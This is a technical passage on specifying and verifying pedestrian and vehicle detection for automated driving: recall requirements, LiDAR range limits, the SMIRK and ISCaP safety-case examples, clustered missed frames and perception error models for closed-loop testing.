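A tracker does not usually pass on the first box it receives, because a single box may be a false positive. In *CarlaNCAP*, for example, a road user counts as perceived only after three consecutive frames. Suppose instead that the tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in five frames. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 m. The tracker still has to report the pedestrian to the planner by 27 m, so the five frames have to start by 34 m.

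If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 60 m, the car moves 1.4 m between frames and gets about 24 frames before the 27 m limit. The last five are the last chance to confirm in time. If p is the recall per frame and frames are independent (which is optimistic, because misses in one encounter tend to come together), the chance of at least three detections in five frames is

*10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.*

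| Recall per frame | At least three detections in five frames | Three in a row within five frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.837 | 0.549 |
| 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.717 |
| 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.875 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.943 |

The same detector can therefore pass or fail depending on the tracker's rule. If the tracker requires detections in any three of five frames, a recall of about 95% is enough to keep failures to one window in a thousand. If it requires three detections in a row, it fails in about one window in 18 at the same recall.

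This recall has to hold between 34 m and 27 m, and an average over all distances can hide a failure there. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled pedestrians within 60 m of the car. The detector finds 99% of the 800 closer than 27 m, but only 70% of the 200 further away. Its overall recall is 93%, although it is weak at the distances where the car still has room to stop.

### Fewer points at longer range

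The detector also has less data to work with at longer range. As an example, an adult can be approximated as a flat shape 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall, scanned by a LiDAR with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 25 m, the beams land about 9 cm apart across the body and 17 cm apart up it, which gives roughly 56 returns. The count falls with the square of the distance, to 14 returns at 50 m and 5 at 80 m. A child 1.1 m tall and 0.35 m wide gives about 6 returns at 50 m, or 3 if a parked car hides half of the child. These estimates account only for geometry, and dark clothing or rain can reduce the counts further.

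The table puts the braking, confirmation and LiDAR estimates together.

| Speed and road | Planner needs the pedestrian by | Five-frame window starts by | LiDAR returns from an adult at the start of the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h, dry | 14 m | 18 m | about 106 |
| 50 km/h, dry | 27 m | 34 m | about 30 |
| 50 km/h, wet (4 m/s²) | 35 m | 42 m | about 20 |
| 80 km/h, dry | 56 m | 67 m | about 8 |

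At 80 km/h the detector has to find people from about eight points, and recall measured at city distances is almost no evidence of whether it can. A manufacturer whose detector falls short at that speed can lower the speed limit in the ODD instead of improving the network. For pedestrians who step out from behind a van, lower speed may be the only remedy. If someone first comes into view at 15 m and confirmation takes half a second, the car must be going no faster than about 25 km/h to avoid hitting them, even with a perfect detector.

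A recall requirement for the 56 to 67 m band should count the people in the test set whom nuScenes scoring leaves out for lack of a sensor signal, because they are still in the road even when they are too far away for the sensor to detect.

### A requirement for pedestrian crossings

The two published requirements with the fullest explanations are both for cameras, so their results do not carry over to LiDAR. Their reasoning is still a useful example.

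Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, consider a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing in the UK in daylight. They start from a requirement on the vehicle, that it shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive three for the detector:

- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on it or close to it, which they take to mean within a metre.
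- It shall miss no pedestrian in more than one frame out of five.
- It shall place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

The stated reason for the 50 m requirement is that a car losing 20 km/h every second needs about that distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes 25 m. Fifty metres is the distance it would cover in three seconds without braking. The requirement is still reasonable, because the other 25 m gives the car 1.5 s for delay and confirmation.

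The one-in-five rule depends on the rest of the system. The camera takes 30 images a second, limited computing power may keep the network from finding everything in every image, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50 cm limit is a judgement about what margin is sufficient. For the person-sized box in the first section, a 50 cm shift along its length lowers the IoU to about 0.29, which counts as a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5.

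Gauerhof and colleagues then tried to check a trained network against these requirements on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars. They report the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-positive rates. For unobstructed pedestrians, the miss rate was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall in the image and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. When something hid more than three-quarters of the body, the rates rose to 26% for the taller group and 62% for the shorter one.

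None of this shows whether the network meets the 50 m requirement, because most pedestrians in JAAD are much closer than 50 m and Gauerhof and colleagues had no pipeline on which to test the one-in-five rule. The explicit requirement at least exposed this gap, which a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would have hidden.

### SMIRK: requirements and results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds if nothing changed speed or direction. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly filter rejects images that do not resemble the training data, to keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. The operational design domain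 (ODD) is a rural road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

The table lists the main detection requirements and the results on the verification data, which the developers had not used in training.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
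| At most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 (fails) | 0.015 |
| No more than one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences within 80 m | 99.87% | 97.7% (fails) |

A further requirement set a position error of at most 50 cm within 80 m, and the largest error was 12.8 cm.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. The last row shows a failure because it uses the threshold stated in the requirement, 99% of sequences, while their results table uses 97%. With the filter on, SMIRK meets the 97% threshold but not the 99% one.

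Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, not from an analysis of crash risk. They then confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it, but this does not show that 93% is safe enough. The two distances have better support. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m limit, and the stopping formula above gives 45 m, which fits the 50 m limit.

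The one-in-five rule and the 50 cm limit come from Gauerhof and colleagues, but the one-in-five rule means something different in SMIRK, which runs at 10 frames a second instead of 30. Five frames last half a second instead of a sixth, so a car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 m in that time instead of 2.8 m.

The 96.1% figure is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images within 80 m, including some that contain no pedestrian. Recall normally counts only images that contain a pedestrian, and by that measure it is 99.9% without the filter and about 98% with it. These are excellent figures, but the more than 150,000 verification images of pedestrians show only three different human figures, all in the same simulator, so they are weak evidence about recall for other people.

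Here too, the average obscures lower recall in harder cases. When the pedestrian was partly outside the image, recall fell to 84%, or 78% with the filter, but these images were only about 0.5% of the total, too few to affect the overall result. For children more than 80 m away, which is outside the ODD, recall was 76%.

Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated scenarios with the complete system. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame every time, but the car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The formula gives a stopping distance of 33 m at that speed, so no improvement in recall would have prevented the collision.

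### Which pedestrians should count

Missing a person seated in a café 30 m from the road hardly affects safety, so many researchers limit the recall requirement to relevant objects. Mori and colleagues define an object as irrelevant if it does not limit the car's safe actions, even under worst-case assumptions about its motion. Using German motorway data, they found that vehicles could be relevant at 250 m or even 400 m, depending on the situation, so they reject the common practice of scoring detectors on every object within a fixed radius.

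For pedestrians, the calculation starts with the area a person could reach. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fast walk of 2.8 m/s in any direction and shifts this area slightly forwards because turning round takes time. A pedestrian is critical if the area overlaps the one the car could reach. Anyone already on the road ahead within twice the braking distance is also critical. This zone is always at least 6 m long, so it still covers a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car.

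In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h takes 1.9 s to cover 27 m, and a pedestrian moving at 2.8 m/s covers 5.4 m in that time. Everyone within about 5.4 m of the car's path at that range should therefore count toward the recall requirement. For someone running at 4 m/s, the fastest pedestrian speed in SMIRK's data, that distance increases to 7.8 m on each side of the path.

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes two other ways to draw the zone. Topan and colleagues compute every worst-case state that the car and the other road user can reach. Lyssenko and colleagues use a map and assume that the car keeps to its lane. This makes the zone smaller, but the result depends on that assumption. Lane perception can also be wrong, and *EPSM* (2025), a metric that scores object and lane detection together, accounts for how lane errors affect which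 objects are critical.

Engineers can also use the planner to determine which detection errors count. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and count an error only if the plan changes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) calls this approach planner-centric. The results apply only to that planner, so a previously harmless miss could become relevant after a software update.

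All of these filters carry a risk, because the recall figure leaves out any pedestrian the filter wrongly discards. Gamerdinger and colleagues measured this risk on simulated accidents. The pedestrians that time-to-collision, the most widely used measure, classified as critical almost always were, but it identified only 3% of the critical ones. Someone waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they step out. The new method identified 45%, with 96% precision.

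If a test set contains 100 critical pedestrians, the filter keeps 45, and the detector finds 44 of those, the reported recall is 98% even though nobody has checked the other 55. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained a model that found 94% of critical road users of all types, but they tuned its decision threshold on the test data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. There is also no agreed definition of a critical pedestrian, and they had to compute the labels from formulas. A safety case should use a generous zone for counting pedestrians as critical and also report recall for all pedestrians.

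### Weighting by risk and slicing by condition

Some misses inside the zone are worse than others. Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment while it went undetected. For a stationary object, this is the stopping formula solved for the deceleration, a. With their 0.3 s delay and no margin, a car at 50 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 27 m needs to brake at 4.2 m/s². At 20 m it needs 6.1 m/s², which they class as imminent danger, and at 15 m, 8.9 m/s².

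Kaul and colleagues applied the method to three detection systems on two public datasets, but only for cars and trucks. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The remaining errors overstate the number of critical ones because the collision check ignores lanes. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the ego vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to find failures worth studying, not for certification.

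Slicing keeps conditions apart instead of combining them into one score. A slice is a named part of the test data, such as night scenes or people partly hidden by vehicles. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage:

1. List the conditions that worry safety engineers. A language model can suggest candidates, which the engineers then review.
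2. Give each slice a weight that rises with severity, exposure and the danger of over-reliance, and falls with how easy the hazard is to detect.
3. Tag frames automatically with rough signals, such as low brightness for night.
4. Add up the weights of the slices each frame belongs to, and examine the highest-scoring frames.
5. Report the results together with how well the data cover each slice.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 camera frames with a small off-the-shelf detector and a budget of 200 frames. Of the frames chosen at random, 34% contained a "critical failure", compared with 98.5% of those chosen by risk. Much of this gap comes from the definition of a critical failure, which requires both that the detector misses someone and that the frame belongs to a risk slice. Selection by risk picks from those slices by design, but 634 of the 1,000 frames had a risk score of zero, so random selection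 could not have been expected to score much above 37%.

The reporting step is more valuable for a safety case. Only two of the 1,000 frames were night scenes and three had glare, and no selection method can make up for that. Hüger would still report the measured result but state that the evidence for night and glare is weak. The selected frames are also chosen to be harder than normal driving, so a team cannot use their recall to estimate recall on the road. It needs a representative sample for the overall figure and a difficult one to look for weaknesses.

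### False positives

Borg and colleagues treat "ghost braking", braking for a pedestrian who is not there, as a separate and possibly fatal hazard. They rate it as less controllable than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can brake for a person the system has missed but can do nothing about sudden braking. In a driverless car, nobody can correct either error.

Within 80 m, SMIRK's anomaly filter cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Misses rose partly because the filter keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once. Many of the original 330 false positives were detections of real children whose predicted boxes overlapped the true ones too little to count as correct. Braking for those children would have been right, so a higher false-positive count does not always mean more danger.

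The unit matters for false positives as well as for misses. A limit of 0.1 per 100 images would allow 36 false positives an hour from a detector that examines ten images a second. SMIRK examines far fewer images because it runs only when the radar reports an object. A three-in-five rule would remove nearly all false positives that appear at random for a single frame, but others persist. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom object that stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a car for 19 seconds while the car travelled at about 8 m/s. They estimate that the phantom would have required a total speed reduction of 7.2 m/s, compared with Euro NCAP's criterion of about 3.5 m/s for a false activation.

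A requirement should also limit how often a false detection causes harmful braking, and engineers should test this limit and recall at the same confidence threshold. Otherwise a manufacturer could report recall at a low threshold and false positives at a high one, even though the detector may not achieve both results at any single threshold.

### A template requirement

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that a perception specification should give a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, provide a template with blanks for the pedestrian's size in pixels, the share hidden from view, the rates of misses and false positives, and the position error. The version below adapts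 the template to LiDAR, adds a perturbation set, and uses example values for the 50 km/h case.

| Field | Example entry | Where the entry comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road user | Adults and children over 1 m tall, standing, walking or running | The ODD. People in wheelchairs or lying in the road need their own entries |
| Range band | 27 to 34 m, within 8 m of the car's path | Stopping distance, confirmation time and running speed |
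| Speed | Up to 50 km/h on a dry road | The ODD and measured braking |
| Visibility | Daylight, with at least half the body in view, including people who return no LiDAR points | The ODD, with separate results for each slice |
| Allowed misses | At most 5% of frames, and fewer than three detections in at most one five-frame window per 1,000 | The tracker's rule and the acceptable risk |
| False positives | A stated maximum per hour of phantoms that would slow the car by more than 3.5 m/s | The hazard analysis |
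| Position error | At most 50 cm between the centres of the boxes | The planner's safety margin |
| Perturbation set | Every LiDAR point moves by up to 2 cm along its beam | Measured sensor error |
| Confidence | 95% for each slice | The safety case |

If the limit on missed frames has to hold for every change in the perturbation set, certified recall in the range band, not just ordinary recall, must be at least 95%.

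The confidence entry determines how much data the team has to collect. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, engineers need 59 pedestrians from separate encounters with no misses. To show that no more than one window in 1,000 fails, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure for each slice. Any failures increase the number of encounters required.

The stopping formula can justify the range band but not the one-in-1,000 target, which is only a placeholder. According to Burton and colleagues, a safety case must include a separate argument, at the level of the whole system, that such targets are sufficient. For a pedestrian detector, that means working out how often a failed window would lead to a crash.

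## From missed frames to crash risk

A linking argument connects the missed frames counted in a detector's test report to the top claim of a safety case, which is about crashes. Many safety cases lack one. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, for example, include a sample claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *The missing link* (2021) that the templates do not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

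The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template that uses probabilities to connect missed frames to crash risk. Each step from the claim about crashes down to the single frame is a deduction, and only the lowest-level claims depend directly on test results or other data.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

Most missed frames harm nobody, so the argument starts by describing the ones that could. A hazardous misperception pattern has two parts. One is a driving situation, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash. The other is the set of error sequences that would cause the wrong action, such as missing the oncoming car for long enough that the planner starts the turn.

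The set has to contain every error sequence that could cause a crash in that situation, because leaving one out makes the calculated risk too low. Including harmless sequences only raises the calculated risk. To look for omissions, engineers can simulate the situation many times and check that every run ending in a crash contains a sequence from the set.

### Three factors and a remainder

For a single pattern, the crash risk is a product of three probabilities:

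*P(crash through this pattern) = P(crash | situation and pattern) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation)*

The first factor is the crash rate once the errors have occurred. The second is the pattern rate, or how often an encounter of this kind contains the dangerous errors. The third is exposure, or how often the car has such an encounter. Salay and colleagues express the risk per state, a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, with one state for each frame.

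The detector mainly affects the pattern rate. The crash rate depends on the planner and the brakes, and exposure depends on the roads. After retraining the detector, engineers can therefore usually recompute only the pattern rate and keep the other two factors.

The total risk is the sum over all patterns, plus a remainder for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the remainder on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. The 0.6% is a share of crashes, so it has to be converted into a rate before it can be added to the other terms. It also describes human drivers, and a driverless car may crash in ways that people rarely do.

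The next step splits the pattern rate by perception conditions, such as rain or an unusual paint finish, which make errors more likely without changing how the car should drive:

*P(pattern | situation) = sum over conditions of P(pattern | situation, condition) × P(condition | situation)*

The last term is the probability of the condition given the situation, which can differ from its overall probability. For instance, rain is more likely than usual when the road is slippery.

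Finally, engineers have to express the pattern rate in terms of single-frame errors, because detector tests measure those. This requires an assumption about how errors in neighbouring frames are related, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern for the LiDAR detector PointPillars, using KITTI, a public driving dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany. Their operational design domain (ODD) is a small city in clear summer daylight, with a speed limit of 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses.

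Suppose an automated car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a stopped car in its lane. Braking comfortably at 2.01 m/s², it needs 30.7 m to stop. It should leave a 4 m gap, so it starts braking 34.7 m away. Stopping takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. During this time, the stopped car could disappear from the planner's list of objects, causing the automated car to stop braking.

The shortest dangerous interruption found using physics and simulation lasts 0.48 s and begins 19.65 m from the stopped car. At that point, a car that has been braking comfortably is travelling at about 7.9 m/s. If it accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 s, it reaches 9.4 m/s with about 15.5 m left. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² needs nearly all of that distance.

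An interruption of 0.48 s spans five frames, and the tracker has to miss the car nine times before it loses it, so a crash takes 14 misses. Salay and colleagues define the pattern as at least 14 misses in the approach, whether or not they are consecutive. If each frame has the same miss probability p and the frames are independent, the chance of this in 55 frames is

*the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ*

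where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

The estimate of p comes from KITTI frames with a car ahead and includes a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence. Scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m form a separate "crowded" condition.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
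| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on the pattern rate | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one encounter in 10,000. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate to 1, as if every occurrence of the pattern ended in a crash. They estimate exposure by assuming a junction every 500 m and a stopped car at each one. The automated car travels 1.11 m per frame, so about 0.0022 of all states mark the end of such an encounter. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

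### What the bound means in hours

Over the 36,000 states in an hour, the bound comes to about 0.008 crashes, or one every 126 hours. Counting encounters gives the same answer, because a car driving steadily at 40 km/h passes 80 junctions an hour, with a risk of about one in 10,000 at each.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate in *MTBF Model for AVs* that people on German motorways drive about 130,000 hours per accident with severe or fatal injuries. They suggest a target of one to ten million hours for automated vehicles. The PointPillars bound is about a thousand times worse than the human figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the bound covers city crashes of any severity.

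The bound of one crash every 126 hours is an upper limit on the crash rate, not a prediction. Counting every occurrence of the pattern as a crash makes it very pessimistic if misses are independent. Fourteen misses scattered over 55 frames do no harm, because the tracker loses the car only after nine in a row. If frames are independent and the miss rates above hold, nine misses in a row would occur in about five encounters per billion, roughly 18,000 times less often than the pattern.

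In other respects the bound is too optimistic. It covers only one pattern, so it leaves out missed pedestrians, false detections and misplaced boxes. The count of 14 misses also assumes that the tracker is already following the stopped car. If the stopped car first comes into view at 34.7 m, perhaps round a bend, the tracker has no earlier track of it. The automated car can then continue at 11.1 m/s for only about 1.2 seconds before even emergency braking is too late, so 12 misses are enough to cause a crash.

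Crowded scenes supply 89% of the total pattern rate, although PointPillars missed a smaller share of cars in them than in normal scenes. Their miss-rate bound is higher only because so few crowded frames were tested. The measured rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means three misses, and Salay and colleagues calculated the margin with a normal approximation, which is poor for so small a count. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence raises the miss-rate bound from 0.110 to about 0.154, the crowded pattern rate to about 0.036, and the final bound to 0.12 crashes an hour, about 16 times the published result. Testing more crowded frames would probably lower the bound with less effort than improving the detector would.

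Engineers can also use the product in reverse to turn a crash target into a requirement. If a car has 80 encounters an hour and every occurrence of the pattern leads to a crash, a target of one crash in a million hours allows the pattern in only one encounter in 80 million. The pedestrian requirement in the previous section used a placeholder of one failed window per 1,000. If a city car has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour and every failed window leads to a crash, this allows a crash every 1,000 hours. The requirement would have to be much stricter, or the safety case would need evidence that most failed windows are harmless.

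### If one miss makes the next more likely

The binomial formula assumes that the detector has the same, independent chance of missing a car in each frame. But successive sweeps of the same stopped car are very similar, and whatever made the detector miss it in one frame is often still there in the next. Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for errors caused by rain or snow, but not for errors caused by the reflectance of a particular car's surface. In their conclusion, they warn that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it is likely to miss it in every later frame. They say that typical and atypical cars need different formulas.

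Even a small number of unusual cars can dominate the result. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises. This adds 0.001 to the pattern rate, ten times the published bound. The per-frame miss rate would rise only from about 5.2% to 5.3%, which is one or two extra misses in the 1,479 normal test frames. An ordinary recall test could not reliably detect that difference.

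In the extreme case, a detector that misses the car in one frame misses it throughout the encounter, so the pattern rate equals the per-frame miss rate. The weighted average of that rate over the two conditions is about 0.07, roughly 700 times the published figure.

For a given miss rate, the pattern rate is highest when every bad encounter has exactly 14 misses, because further misses in the same encounter don't raise it. This is worse than the all-or-nothing case. At a miss rate of 0.067, there are on average 3.7 misses in 55 frames, enough to put 14 in 26% of encounters and none in the rest. In general, for a miss rate p, the pattern rate can be as high as 55p/14.

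| Assumption about misses | Pattern rate per encounter | Bound on crashes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent (Salay and colleagues) | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Independent, with the exact margin for crowded scenes | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
| One miss means the detector misses every frame | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Worst possible grouping | 0.27 | 22 |

Assuming a crash rate of 1 does not compensate for this. That rate is pessimistic when misses are scattered, because the tracker bridges the gaps. But when 14 misses come in a row, the tracker loses the car, and a crash rate close to 1 may be realistic.

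Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car example for a camera detector. They describe the same nine misses plus five but use the per-frame miss rate of 0.23 directly as the pattern rate. This gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or about 18 crashes an hour. Much of the gap from the PointPillars result comes from skipping the step from frames to encounters, so the two figures are weak evidence of which detector is safer. At such a high miss rate, the independent formula would give a higher pattern rate, about 0.38, because an average approach already contains nearly 13 misses. Assuming independence is therefore optimistic only when misses are fairly rare.

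### How misses cluster in practice

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) found in simulation that the length of detection gaps affected collisions more than the overall detection rate did. The real data below show that long gaps are much more common than they would be if missed frames were independent.

In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) measured how many frames a detector takes to find a new object in general video. If frames were independent, they would have expected the Faster R-CNN detector to take more than 100 frames for 0.4% of objects, but it took that long for 3.6%. For the R-FCN detector, the expected share was 5.3% and the actual share was 10.2%. They attribute the excess to "hard instances", and the examples they show are blurred, partly hidden or very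 low in resolution. Their test set had only 666 objects, many of them animals, so the exact ratios should not be applied to LiDAR on a road.

In the driving data, some vehicles go unmatched for many consecutive frames. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle in the automated car's own lane that the detector BEVFusion failed to match for 160 frames, or about 16 seconds. BEVFusion missed about 44% of cars in that dataset, so if frames were independent, the chance of 160 misses in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. In another dataset, labelled at two frames a second, the car directly ahead went unmatched for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. Some of these may not be complete misses, because Kaul and colleagues count a detection as a miss if its centre is more than 2 m from the true one. They note that a planner could cope with a box 2.1 m out.

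Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. Of 25,200 frames, 17 had misses that could lead to a severe crash if the car ahead were standing still and the automated car were driving at the speed limit. These 17 frames came from just three events, whereas if misses this rare were independent, nearly all would be isolated frames. Three events are too few to estimate reliably how long gaps in detection last.

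Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of missed frames by the probability of being in a dangerous situation, as though each missed frame were a separate chance of a crash, and get an average of 0.4 hours between crashes. Counting the three events instead of the 17 frames would raise this to about 2.4 hours. Ignoring clustering therefore made their estimate too pessimistic, whereas in ISCaP it makes the pattern look too rare. They acknowledge the problem and plan to include the duration of errors in future work.

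A tracker can have the same assumption built in. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI in which a detector loses a distant car for three frames, probably because of its range and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Suppose a tracker initially assigns a 99.9% probability that the car exists and treats each miss as an independent 5% event. After three misses, that probability falls to 11%, so the tracker may drop a car that is still there. Motro and Ghosh add a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist between frames. The probability after three misses is then 87.5%. However, the benefit in their full test was small. With a strong detector, the tracking accuracy score rose from 86.4 to 86.6, perhaps because their tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others.

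These studies make independence hard to defend, but none of them measures the distribution that ISCaP requires, that of misses per encounter as a car approaches a stopped vehicle. To measure it, a team would have to record many complete approaches, label every frame and count the misses in each approach. The KITTI frames that Salay and colleagues used give a per-frame average, which cannot show how the misses are grouped.

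### A bound without independence

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by analysing a much simpler car. It drives at constant speed along a straight road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The car brakes as hard as the road surface allows as soon as a single distance estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold leaves room for several frames before braking would be too late, so the car hits an obstacle only if perception fails in all of them.

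The chance that every frame fails cannot be higher than the chance that any particular one does. Therefore

*P(collision with an obstacle) ≤ the smallest single-frame failure probability in that stretch.*

This holds however the failures are grouped. For this car, all-or-nothing failure really is the worst case.

In their example, there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, and the failure probability in the chosen frame is below 0.001. Multiplying the two gives less than one collision per 100,000 km. If each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the collision limit has at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

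The amount of data needed is manageable. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.0005 and the true obstacle rate is one per 2,000 km. To show with 90% overall confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 and that obstacles appear less than once per 1,000 km, a team would need about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of road data. It would have an 80% chance of establishing each limit. Together, the limits would put the collision rate below one per million kilometres. The road data can come from another source and be reused when the detector changes.

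Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors in different frames are independent only when they want to prove that a system is unsafe. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together, so independence is the most favourable case a developer could reasonably hope for. A system that misses its safety target under this assumption would also miss it under a more realistic model.

The simple bound holds only if the car brakes after a single detection. Such a car would also brake for every false positive, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat as harmless in the example but recognise as dangerous on a real road. The three-in-five confirmation rule from the previous section requires more than one detection, so the bound no longer holds. Under that rule, at 95% recall, about one window in 1,000 fails if misses are independent, but one in 12 would fail if they were grouped in the worst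 way.

Second, the extra frames in a long approach do not lower the calculated crash risk. This matters little on a road with one obstacle per 100 km. In the ISCaP example, the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m, or 200 times as often. Keeping collisions there below one per 100,000 km would require a single-frame failure probability under five in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 separate encounters without a failure.

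A practical safety case will probably need something between the two methods. The team could group encounters by factors that make misses persist, such as unusual vehicles or dark paint, and measure the pattern rate directly in each group. Independence might then be a fair approximation for the remaining misses within a group, but the team would have to test that on complete approaches.

### Which quantity a certificate has to bound

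To support this argument, a certificate has to bound the pattern rate, P(pattern | situation, condition). For the stopped car, that means an upper limit on the share of encounters in which changes within the perturbation set could cause 14 or more misses.

Certified recall limits only the per-frame miss rate. Suppose a detector has a certified recall of 95% on frames that represent these encounters well. Changes within the perturbation set can then cause it to miss at most 5% of those frames. If misses are independent, the pattern occurs in about four encounters in ten million. If misses are grouped in the worst possible way, it occurs in one in five. Both figures are consistent with 95% certified recall, so a safety case also needs evidence about how the uncertified frames are distributed among encounters.

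## Testing perception errors in closed loop

A recorded test set cannot show how missed detections change the way the car drives. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian 30 m ahead in a recording made at 50 km/h. On the road, the car would keep its speed and take its next sweep from 1.4 m closer. If the detector had found the pedestrian, the car would have started to brake, and every later sweep would come from a different place. In the recording, the next sweep is the same either way, because a human driver had already chosen the speed.

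Salay and colleagues avoided this problem in the stopped-car example by counting every dangerous run of misses as a crash. Measuring the crash rate instead requires closed-loop analysis, in which perception errors change how the car drives and its driving changes what it perceives next. One way is to simulate the sensors and run the real detector on synthetic LiDAR or camera data. This takes a lot of computing, and the detector may make different mistakes on synthetic data than on real data.

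### Building a perception error model

A perception error model skips the sensors. It takes the true scene in a simulator and returns the scene the vehicle would perceive. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

*perceived world = true world + error*

The test represents the true world as a list of the objects around the car. A perception error can remove an object from the list, add one that does not exist, or change an object's class, position or size. The real driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, then responds to the altered list.

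They built their models from public data in five steps:

1. Collect pairs of true and perceived scenes. They replayed the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The nuScenes labels gave the true objects twice a second.
2. Match each reported object to a labelled one. They allowed matches up to 10 m apart.
3. Group the pairs by location and visibility. They divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, with four levels of visibility in each cell.
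4. Fit the errors in each group. Position errors follow a normal distribution in range and bearing. For detection, they used a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the software detected it one step earlier.
5. Connect the model to a simulator. They added a custom sensor to SVL, an open-source driving simulator, which sends the true objects to the model and the altered list to Apollo's planner.

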